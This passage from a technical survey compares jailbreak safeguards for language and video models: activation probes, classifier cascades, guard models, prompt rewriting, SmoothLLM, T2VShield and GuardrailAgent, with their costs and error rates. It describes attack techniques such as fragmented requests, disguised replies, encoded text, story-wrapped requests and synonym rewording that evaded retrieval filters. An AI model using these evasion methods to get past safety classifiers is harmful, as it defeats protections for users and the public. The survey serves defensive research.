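A deployer of a closed model cannot use probes or steering vectors carried over from another model. The experiments show that these often work, sometimes nearly as well as those built for the receiving model, but every experiment needed read or write access to that model. Better mappings between models will not remove this requirement.

Surrogate detectors and optimised prefixes are both available today. A surrogate detector supports the argument's conclusion because it protects the closed model by filtering prompts from outside. An optimised prefix is a real exception to premise 3, though a fragile one. It is so easy to add that a deployer could reasonably use it alongside a filter after testing it on the exact model version in use, but relying on the prefix alone would be risky.

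## What the provider can do inside its own model

The provider of a closed model can run all the defences that a deployer cannot run through an API, as Hu and colleagues note for Gradient Cuff.

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on the probes they had built for their companies' commercial models. The papers give some idea of how useful access to a model's internals is to its provider.

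### From two filters to one

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2025, did not use a probe. The classifiers were language models trained to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written set of rules, called a "constitution", guided the creation of their training examples. One classifier read the prompt, and another read the reply without seeing the prompt.

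Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses of this arrangement. Some attackers hid a harmful request by scattering it in fragments through harmless text. Others got the model to reply in disguised language, which sometimes made sense only alongside the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

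They replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and reply together as the model writes the reply. The classifier is still model-agnostic because it uses only text. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

To test each system, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to break it, a practice called red-teaming. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight assigned questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier.

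The next version used a cascade to reduce the cost. A small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to one roughly three times its size. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that. Overall, the cascade cost 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier. A factor of 3 came from a newer, more efficient version of the larger classifier, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself. Testers in the bounty programme found no method that answered all eight questions, but experts outside it did, with automated tools and considerable effort.

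### A probe that reads every layer

The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the protected model. The probe uses the logistic formula given earlier, but h now contains the activations of all the layers, joined into one list. The probe scores every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

A single token can get a high score by accident. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of 16 consecutive tokens:

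z̄_t = (1/16) · Σ_k (w · h_{t−k} + b), for k = 0 to 15

At run time they use a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then stores only one number between tokens.

The labels cause another difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, even though a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those paragraphs as harmless. The loss function avoids this by giving most weight to the positions where the probe sees the most harm:

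L = Σ_t q_t · loss(label, sigmoid(z̄_t)), with q_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

If the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −2 and 3, the weights q are 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.07, whereas equal weights would raise it to 2.06 because the first two positions look harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 3.03, almost all of it from the false alarm at the third position. A severe penalty makes sense because one false alarm cuts off the rest of a reply.

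Cunningham and colleagues compared this probe with the two classifiers from the cascade on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the small classifier and almost as few as the larger one. It did worse when it read fewer layers or lacked the averaging or the weighting. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

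The most effective combination was the probe with the larger classifier. Their scores agreed less closely than those of the two classifiers did, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. In production, the probe checks every exchange, and if its score passes a threshold, the larger classifier checks the exchange too. The software then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

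With a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −1, the result is 0.65.

### Four systems compared

The table gives the results that Cunningham and colleagues report for the four systems. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Refusals of production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
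| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system ran for a month, ending on 1 January 2026, in a "shadow deployment" on Claude Sonnet 4.5, checking real traffic without acting on the results. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the whole system flagged about 50. Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the system. The one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find, and no method got the model to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

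The reduction in cost is large and clear. The evidence for better security is weaker, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the production system and the old pair were equally hard to break, a split at least as favourable to the production system would occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the bounty rules and four of the eight questions between tests.

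Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that their production system refused 0.05% of traffic, far below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues' system refused. But their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, and the production system refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. Adding the probe thus greatly reduced the compute the safeguard needs but did not make it more accurate on harmless traffic.

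### Why a probe costs so little

A linear probe needs about two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with L layers and d numbers per layer, it needs 2 · L · d operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 numbers:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A separate guard model with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The dimensions assumed for the probe may be too small for Gemma 3 27B, but even with 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, it would need 667,000 operations, still about 12,000 times fewer than the guard model.

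The calculation leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations, because the provider has to produce them anyway to answer the request. A deployer that runs a probe on a surrogate model has to produce them separately. With a surrogate of 7 billion weights, this would take about 14 billion operations per token before the probe ran, more than the guard model needs. Probes therefore save computation only for whoever runs the protected model.

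### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes had to distinguish these prompts from ordinary programming questions and from legitimate security work, which can look very similar. They read only the prompt, at a layer halfway through the model.

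Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. A simple probe scores each token and takes the average, so a short harmful request can disappear in a long document. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request and score 5, while all the others score −1. The average is

(100 × 5 − 99,900 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.994

which is almost the same as for a harmless document. An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but many slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh a few important ones.

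Kramár and colleagues first replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several scoring vectors v_k, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each one finds anywhere in the prompt:

score = Σ_k max over j of (v_k · y_j)

where y_j is the activation of token j after a small neural network has processed it. A harmful passage now counts in full however long the prompt is. But a harmless prompt with 900,000 tokens also offers 900,000 chances of a stray high score. The design they selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A single odd token then has less effect, while a harmful passage still stands out.

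The table shows how some of these detectors performed. The last column combines all the error rates in the study and gives by far the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Adaptive attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
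| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 probe designs. They tested one design from the end of the search, and it had a weighted error of 2.53%.

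In the paper's results, the best probes outperformed only the smallest language model used as a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both made fewer weighted errors than any probe, though at more than 10,000 times the cost. The paper's statement, in places, that its best probes outperform language models used as classifiers is therefore true only of Flash-Lite.

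A cascade of a probe and a language model gives the provider most of the advantages of both. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when Flash handled about 8% of the prompts. The margins of error are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. The research contributed to the probes Google now runs on Gemini in its public products.

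Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker works around the defence. For the test prompts in the "adaptive" column, a language model hid harmful requests inside stories, and an automatic check confirmed that Gemini's response was still harmful. The selected probe missed more than 40% of these prompts. The multi-turn results may partly reflect a shortage of examples, since the training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks.

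Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of Anthropic's probe with the text classifiers does not show how the probe handles very long documents, because they cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. One of the Gemini baselines used a similar moving average and flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic's probe may do better because it reads every layer, while that baseline read only one. False alarms are also less of a problem for a probe that only escalates.

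### What probes detect

A probe may learn to recognise dangerous topics instead of dangerous requests. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), Schwarz tested this with pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing it after an attack. He trained simple probes for five open-weight models on openly harmful requests and everyday instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests.

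The probes were almost perfect on broad test data, with an AUROC of at least 0.996, but their AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 matched pairs. They still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones, including 69 of the 70 for the Llama 3.1 8B probe.

In most pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner, but a filter needs one threshold for all requests. Suppose one pair scores 5 (harmful) and 4 (legitimate), and another scores 3 and 2. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches the harmful request at 3 also blocks the legitimate one at 4. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using matched pairs, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%.

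Schwarz trained each probe on only 200 requests, far fewer than a provider would use. Training directly on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models he tested, so the activations do contain the information. A provider can therefore reduce the problem with better training data. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that resemble attacks in their training data, and their selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short questions of this kind in the test. That rate is much lower than in Schwarz's experiment, but about ten times the probe's false positive rate on ordinary short prompts.

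Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether detectors apply the rule they are supposed to enforce. In one example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept it for 400 days. A guard model correctly flags the case, but it still does so when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one.

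Every guard model and probe the researchers tested had this problem, which they call rule blindness. Some of the guard models never receive a written rule, so they could not have passed. Latent Policy Guard does receive one, which makes its failure more telling. It identified the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, yet its verdicts hardly changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the behaviour. Only step-by-step reasoning, which takes longer, overcame the problem. A deployer that wants to enforce its own rules can't assume that a fast detector will apply them just because it accepts them as text.

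### A new model needs a new probe

A probe takes little compute because it has access to the model's activations, but that access also ties it to one model. Cunningham and colleagues did their analysis with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 and uses a probe on that model's activations. If a successor has different internal coordinates, the old probe's weights would be as useless there as in another company's model.

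The provider can reuse its labelled conversations by running them through the new model, fitting new probe weights and choosing a new threshold. Fitting takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues found that recomputing the activations during training was faster than storing and reloading them, and they could train several versions of the probe at once. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction from ten labelled pairs, though they needed further labelled cases to choose the layer and the threshold. When they applied one threshold to several domains, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

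Testing takes more work, because the 1,736 hours of red-teaming covered one probe on one model, and only new tests can show whether the next version is as hard to break. Even the software around the probe needs retesting, because Anthropic found that bugs in such software could act as jailbreaks.

The external classifier avoids some of this work because it reads only text and can stay in place when the protected model changes. A model-agnostic filter is therefore useful to the provider too. Cunningham and colleagues compare systems that protected different Claude models, reasoning that security depends mainly on the classifier.

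### Whose policy the safeguards enforce

The argument's last premise is that the provider's protection does not meet every deployer's need, although it is substantial for the most dangerous requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers, a bug bounty programme and rapid responses to new jailbreaks among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. It describes the remaining catastrophic risk as low but not negligible. The security company NeuralTrust reports that a probe also screens all the model's traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious conversations to a language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses a cascade, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology for closer inspection.

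A deployer is unlikely to build a better defence than Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons, because Anthropic has the model's activations, data from several rounds of paid attacks and traffic from all its customers. Most deployers also have little reason to want a different policy on this subject.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, legitimate customers want different things. Opus 5 has the same cyber safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it lets every customer search for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that safety classifiers intervened in 5% of cases on FrontierBench, a capability benchmark, down from 42%. This was a clear improvement for a company that sells programming tools. A bank with a customer-service assistant has no use for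 vulnerability searches and might prefer to keep blocking them.

The bank can do that with its own filter, which can block anything the provider allows. But no external filter can make the provider allow something it blocks, so a deployer that wants looser rules depends on the provider. A security firm that needs to examine compiled programs, for example, has to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which the company lifts some blocks for approved customers.

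Many rules have nothing to do with catastrophic misuse. A pharmacy may want its assistant never to recommend a dose, and a school may want to exclude subjects that are harmless for adults. Anthropic trained the classifiers in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* paper on weapons, and the Gemini probes in the main study target cyberattacks, so neither would detect a dose recommendation.

Deployers also have little way of knowing how the provider's safeguards affect their own products. The 0.05% rate is an average over Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic. A company that serves biologists would probably see more refusals, because the probe tends to flag harmless science. It would have to measure its own rate.

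When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with developing other frontier language models, and it initially planned to hide these limits from users. The original system card said they "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage quoted in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 calls this the initial version of the safeguard. Under that version, an affected deployer would have received worse answers without being told why. The replacement passes such requests to an Opus model, according to a reposted copy of the card, *claude fable 5*.

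The fourth premise therefore holds for any deployer that has its own rules or needs to know how well its safeguard works. It is weakest for a deployer that only wants to prevent the catastrophic misuse the provider already targets.

### Probe scores and steering as paid features

Providers could give deployers some of the benefits of internal access without handing over activations. The API could return a probe's score with each reply, and the deployer could choose its own threshold. A provider could also let deployers upload labelled examples of what they want to block, then fit a custom probe to those examples and run it alongside the model.

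Custom probes would add little computation. Each needs 377,000 operations per token, so 100 would need about 38 million, less than 0.5% of what a guard model with 4 billion weights needs. But the provider would have to keep each customer's examples, refit every probe for each new model and help customers choose new thresholds. The two audits suggest that customers would also need carefully matched examples, since a custom probe could otherwise learn the topic instead of the rule.

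Security is a stronger objection, because an attacker could open an account, watch how the score changes as they reword a prompt, and keep the versions that lower it. They would learn much less from a refusal. The provider could reduce this risk by returning only "above" or "below", or by offering scores only to approved customers. Copying is less of a concern, because a single score reveals far less about a model than thousands of activations do.

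Steering would be riskier to sell because it changes what the model does. A provider could offer a few directions it had tested and allow only positive strengths, so that customers could make the model more cautious but not less. The provider would still have to check each direction for side effects on quality and refit it for every new model.

The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces compared earlier have no documented field for a probe score or a steering strength. The closest feature is the category and explanation that the Claude API returns when a classifier ends a reply, but these cover only Anthropic's own policy and appear only after Anthropic's system has decided to intervene. Companies that host open-weight models could offer both a probe score and a steering control more easily, since they have full access to the models and the weights are already public. Deployers that use a closed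 model can get these features only if the provider adds them.

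## How filters that see only inputs and outputs are built

A model-agnostic filter works using only the prompt, the output and its own rules or training, so it would treat two models alike if they gave the same reply to the same prompt. Defences that reword the prompt or send it several times are also model-agnostic if they need only the model's replies.

Calling a defence "model-agnostic" may mean that it needs no access to a model's internals, that it works on any model without retuning, or that it works equally well on every model. The first step of Gradient Cuff, which counts refusals among repeated replies, is model-agnostic only in the first sense. Its cut-off needs retesting on each model, and it works poorly on models that rarely refuse. Wang and colleagues criticise existing guardrails because many do not adapt readily to other models or attacks.

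A filter that reads only prompts needs the least retuning, but like a surrogate detector, it helps only with prompts that the protected model would have answered.

### Keyword and readability rules

The filter that needs the least computation blocks any prompt containing a word on a list of forbidden words. In the *T2VShield* tests of video defences, Liang and colleagues checked 100 prompts this way in 0.1 seconds. The list removed 20% to 26% of the successful attacks on each of five video models. It misses harmful requests that avoid the listed words, and it can block harmless ones, such as a request for a "shot" of a sunset.

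A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a small language model that the deployer runs:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ_i log p(token i | earlier tokens))

where n is the number of tokens. If the average log-probability is −3, the perplexity is about 20. If it is −7, the perplexity is about 1,100. Some automated attacks add a string of unreadable characters to a prompt, which raises its perplexity sharply. According to Wang and colleagues, the method works only against attacks of this kind. A jailbreak in fluent English passes, while a harmless prompt in a language the small model knows poorly may not.

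### Guard models on the prompt

A guard model judges the meaning of a prompt. Many guard models are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and the deployer can turn the logits of these two words into a score:

score = sigmoid(z_unsafe − z_safe)

A difference of 1 between the guard model's logits gives a score of 0.73. The software blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. A deployer who runs the guard model has these logits even if the protected model's API returns none.

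*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards on more than 1,400 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. Llama Guard 4, released by Meta in 2025, has 12 billion weights and reads both prompts and replies. PromptGuard, also from Meta, has 86 million weights and reads only prompts. OpenAI Moderation is a service that accepts prompts and replies. The table gives the share of attacks each guard flagged at the prompt or reply stage, in tests with the open-weight model ChatGLM3-6B.

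| Guard | All attacks | A well-known persona template | Encoded text | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 53.5% | 100% | 0% | 43.8% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 39.6% | 55.2% | 0% | 49.2% | 2.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 72.0% | 49.0% | 100% | 54.0% | 0.1% |

PromptGuard caught every use of the persona template but no encoded text, while Llama Guard 4 caught all the encoded text but only half of the persona prompts. Running both would take little more computation than running Llama Guard 4 alone, because PromptGuard is about 140 times smaller. Blocking anything either guard flagged would wrongly block at most 0.7% of the harmless test prompts. The rate could be higher in a real product, because ChatGPT wrote those prompts and many are as simple as asking for help with an email to a professor.

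The guard also takes time. Wang and colleagues measure this as the difference between two average response times:

extra delay = T(guard and model) − T(model alone)

A deployer can reduce the delay by sending the prompt to the guard and the protected model at the same time, and holding back the reply until the guard finishes. If the guard takes 0.3 seconds and the model needs 0.5 seconds to produce its first word, the guard adds no delay. However, the deployer also pays to generate replies to prompts that the guard blocks.

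A guard that reads each message separately can miss a request that an attacker has split into innocent-looking questions. To catch it, the guard has to read the whole conversation so far, so each check takes longer as the conversation grows.

Deployers can also rent a filter. Amazon's Bedrock service has an ApplyGuardrail operation that takes a text labelled as input or output and returns whether the customer's guardrail intervened. It does not call a model, so the text can come from any provider. Google's Model Armor has one operation for screening prompts and another for screening replies. These services are designed to work without access to the model's internals, but a deployer still has to measure how well they work with its own model and users.

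### Rewriting the prompt and adding instructions

Instead of allowing or blocking a prompt, the system can rewrite it. Another language model rewords the prompt to remove the harmful part, and the protected model receives the new version. This adds one generation before the protected model starts, and it fails if the harmful meaning survives or the rewriter changes a legitimate request.

Simple rewriting of prompts does very little to stop attacks. When Liang and colleagues used LLaVA, an open-weight model that takes text and images as input, to rewrite prompts for the video model Open-Sora, attacks succeeded 51.1% of the time, compared with 52.9% without a defence. Breaking up sensitive words with dots or hyphens also hardly helped on Open-Sora, since a video model can still depict a broken-up word if it recognises it.

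Added safety instructions take even less compute, since they only lengthen the prompt slightly. Like any system prompt, they work only while the model follows them. Hu and Hooi used four families of attack to test a fixed instruction to refuse harmful requests. The instruction lowered the average attack success rate from 17.4% to 15.7% on Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, a closed Google model, and from 37.9% to 31.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate of one family, which hides the request in code, stayed at 57.0% on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B.

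### Asking the model more than once

SmoothLLM relies on the fact that an attack that an algorithm has optimised character by character may stop working if a few characters change. The software makes several copies of the prompt, changes a random selection of characters in each, and sends them all to the model. It then checks which replies are refusals and returns a reply from the majority group.

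Suppose that the model refuses each altered copy with probability r, independently of the others. With five copies, the probability of a majority of refusals is

P = Σ_k C(5, k) · r^k · (1 − r)^(5 − k), for k = 3 to 5

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of five. If r is 0.7, P is 84%, so voting improves on a single altered copy. If r is 0.3, P is only 16%, and voting does worse than a single copy. The vote amplifies whatever the model tends to do, which makes the defence weakest on models that seldom refuse.

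SmoothLLM must generate N responses for every prompt, harmless or not. Changing individual text characters in a prompt also tends to leave a persuasive story or role-play intact, because the model can still understand it.

### Checking the reply, including streamed text

A guard model can score the reply with the same formula. This check can catch an attack whose prompt looked harmless, but only after the deployer has paid to generate the reply. The guard should receive the prompt along with the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

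Using the same guard to check both prompts and replies adds less protection than one might expect. Chang and colleagues selected jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies from ChatGLM3-6B. Llama Guard 4 flagged 59.2% of these prompts. If it were equally good at checking replies, and its errors on prompts and replies were independent, it would also have flagged about 59% of the replies to the prompts it had missed. It flagged only 13.7% of them, and OpenAI Moderation flagged 3.1%. A deployer may therefore gain more by checking replies with a different guard.

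Many products stream text to the user while the model is still writing, which makes the output check harder. If a reply has 1,000 tokens and the model writes 50 per second, a user waits at least 20 seconds when the software holds back the whole reply until the guard has checked it. If the software instead releases the text in checked pieces of 50 tokens, the first piece can appear after about one second.

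Shortening the wait takes more computation. If the guard rereads the whole reply at each of the 20 checks, it processes 50 + 100 + … + 1,000 = 10,500 tokens instead of 1,000. Restricting it to the latest 200 tokens reduces this to 3,700, but the guard can then miss a harmful answer spread over a longer passage. Even with full rereading, the user may already have seen parts of an answer that look harmless separately before the guard detects that they are harmful together. Video services that return a finished file avoid this problem, because the deployer can check the whole file before showing it.

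### T2VShield: reasoning about a prompt before rewriting it

T2VShield combines prompt rewriting with checks on the finished video. The rewriting has four stages, all carried out by a model such as LLaVA:

1. The model describes what the prompt literally depicts, what its author probably wants and what effect the video should have.
2. It names the type of risk, lists the words that cause it and plans how to remove, replace or generalise them.
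3. It writes a new prompt according to that plan.
4. It checks the new prompt for remaining risks, and the system rejects the request if it finds any.

In one example, a prompt produced a video of a frightening clown sticking out its tongue at the camera. After the defence rewrote the prompt, the video showed a smiling clown waving. This is a success for the defence, but someone making a horror film would get the wrong video without receiving a refusal.

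The rewriter also receives examples, because Liang and colleagues found that models followed abstract safety instructions poorly without them. The examples come from 143 safe and 717 harmful videos with descriptions, taken from the SafeWatch dataset. The software converts each description and four frames of each video into embeddings, and measures the similarity between two examples as

similarity = 0.7 · cos(texts) + 0.3 · cos(images)

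If the texts of two examples have a cosine of 0.8 and their images a cosine of 0.5, their combined similarity is 0.71. The software builds a network by linking two examples of the same class if their similarity exceeds 0.7, and a safe example to a harmful one if it exceeds 0.3.

For a new prompt x, the software ranks each harmful example j by

score(j) = cos(x, text j) + 0.2 · (average similarity to linked harmful examples)

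where an example without a link contributes zero to the average. The second term favours harmful examples that resemble many others, so an oddity is less likely to rank first. For each harmful example it selects, the software adds the most similar safe example linked to it. The rewriter thus gets pairs that show how a harmful scene differs from a related harmless one.

### T2VShield's checks at three time scales

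Harmful material may appear in only a few frames of a video. A filter that samples frames at wide intervals can miss it, and one that looks at single frames can miss an event that unfolds over several seconds. T2VShield therefore examines the whole video as well as overlapping clips of about 15 frames and about five frames.

An image classifier checks each segment for explicit or violent frames. A vision-language model also describes each segment in words, and text classifiers check the descriptions. If any check flags a segment, the system rejects the whole video.

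This rule catches brief violations, but it also accumulates false alarms. A 60-frame video has one full-length segment, four clips of 15 frames and 12 clips of five frames, even without overlap. With an image check and a text check for each, that makes 34 checks. If each wrongly flagged a harmless segment 0.5% of the time and the errors were independent, the system would reject

1 − 0.995³⁴ ≈ 16%

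of harmless videos. Real errors overlap, so the rate would probably be lower. Liang and colleagues report that the quality of harmless Open-Sora videos hardly changed, with a Fréchet Video Distance of 634.5 with the defence and 639.1 without it. A distance of this kind does not measure how many harmless requests the system rejects.

The contribution of each part is clearest in a test on Open-Sora that added them one at a time:

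| Parts in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Simple rewriting by LLaVA | 51.1% |
| Simple rewriting and output checks | 42.2% |
| Rewriting in four stages | 44.7% |
| Four stages and retrieved examples | 29.7% |
| Four stages, examples and output checks | 22.4% |

Retrieved examples made the largest difference, 15 percentage points. The evidence for the network of links is weaker. In the same test, a simpler search using only similarity gave 31.4% and the full network gave 26.3%. But this second test apparently repeats the configuration that scored 29.7% in the table, so differences of a few points may be noise.

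The filter needs no access to the video model's internals, but its effectiveness also depends on the rewriter. The attack success rate was 33.6% with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rewriter and below 20% with GPT-4o or DeepSeek.

### T2VShield on commercial video services

Liang and colleagues also tested T2VShield on three closed services, Pika, Luma and Kling. The table shows the attack success rates with T2VShield and with the simpler external defences.

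| Defence | Pika | Luma | Kling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 28.7% | 75.5% |
| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 21.5% | 56.6% |
| Toxicity classifier on the prompt | 25.6% | 23.5% | 61.9% |
| Splitting up sensitive words | 25.7% | 24.9% | 65.3% |
| Frame classifier | 29.1% | 24.4% | 75.3% |
| Classifier on a description of the video | 30.2% | 26.7% | 74.1% |
| Review by GPT-4o | 28.4% | 22.9% | 73.7% |
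| T2VShield | 14.7% | 14.2% | 9.1% |

These results are direct evidence that an external filter can protect a closed system. Human reviewers found similar reductions, for example from 74.4% to 11.3% on Kling. The average reduction across the three services is 32.5 percentage points, but it depends heavily on Kling, where T2VShield removed 88% of the successful attacks, compared with only about half on Pika and Luma.

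The result for Kling is hard to explain. Before rewriting, Kling produced harmful videos far more readily than Pika, but after the same kind of rewriting it produced fewer than Pika. The simpler output checks removed almost nothing on Kling, so it is unclear whether the output checks account for this. The paper gives no explanation beyond the general strength of the method.

The toxicity classifier removed 18% of successful attacks on all three commercial services, but only 2% on CogVideoX and none on Open-Sora. A prompt classifier blocks the same prompts for every model, so the commercial tests may have used a different selection of prompts. If so, the commercial results can't be safely compared directly with those for the open models.

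GPT-4o's performance is also puzzling. It judged whether each attack had succeeded, but as a filter it removed only 2% of the successful attacks on Kling. It should have caught most of the videos it later counted as harmful, unless the two roles used different instructions, frames or thresholds. The human scores make it unlikely that the main result is an artefact, but the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

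The paper has other, more obvious inconsistencies. The list of contributions names Sora as one of the closed systems, but the experiments use Luma. For T2VShield on Open-Sora, the main comparison gives an attack success rate of 17.2%, but the test of individual parts gives 22.4%. The discussion of speed also misattributes several results. It gives adversarial training's 0.0% attack success rate as the result of splitting up sensitive words, and the keyword filter's 44.1% as the rate without any defence.

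T2VShield added about 17 seconds per video on CogVideoX. Users who already wait minutes for a video might accept that delay, but it would be far too long for a chat assistant. A deployer would also need a powerful processor or a rented model to run the checks.

### GuardrailAgent: searching a library of known attacks

GuardrailAgent uses retrieval to check text. It has a library of about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts, summaries of 30 research papers on attacks, and about 900 replies that earlier jailbreaks produced. It first compares a new prompt with the three most similar jailbreak prompts in the library and blocks the new prompt if the match is close. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the prompt follows one of the strategies in the summaries. If the prompt passes, GuardrailAgent compares the protected model's reply with the stored replies, unless that reply is a refusal.

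Chang and colleagues ran these checks with GPT-4.1-mini and detected 93.1% to 94.0% of attacks on three models: ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They chose weakly protected models so that the filter's effect would be easy to measure. The detection rate was lower, at 88.5%, for the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies from ChatGLM3-6B.

GuardrailAgent flagged 1.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. This difference makes the comparison somewhat favourable to GuardrailAgent, because a lower threshold would let Llama Guard 4 catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Some of the false alarms occurred because the library contains role-play prompts with no harmful purpose. For example, a harmless request for a debugging exercise matched a prompt that asks the model to act as a coding mentor.

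The library also includes prompts from two of the automated attack methods in the test, and the summaries describe others. Detection reached 100% for attacks that reuse a fixed template, but only 70% to 91% for two methods that rewrite each prompt repeatedly. Similarity search works less well on new prompts than on those copied from other attackers.

Chang and colleagues tried to evade the library by having GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms. Of these, 232 no longer matched the stored prompts. Of those, 48 also passed the check against attack strategies, and 20 of the 48 produced harmful behaviour. The two checks complement each other, but the researchers reworded the prompts to evade only the similarity search, and an attacker who also adapted to the strategy check might do better.

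The system can add attacks to its library without human help. When a prompt passes the input check but the output check flags the reply, the system stores the prompt to compare with later ones. When the library started empty, the input check's detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. The system can learn only from attacks that the output check flags, and in the test on successful jailbreaks, that check caught 15.9% of those the input check had missed.

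GuardrailAgent's input check takes 6.8 seconds on average, and its output check takes another 3.6 seconds. Most of the delay comes from calls to the external language model. A harmless request has to pass both checks, which costs about $0.009, or $9,000 for a million requests. A deployer could run a cheap guard first and send only suspicious prompts to GuardrailAgent, as in a cascade.

### A defence that writes its own rules

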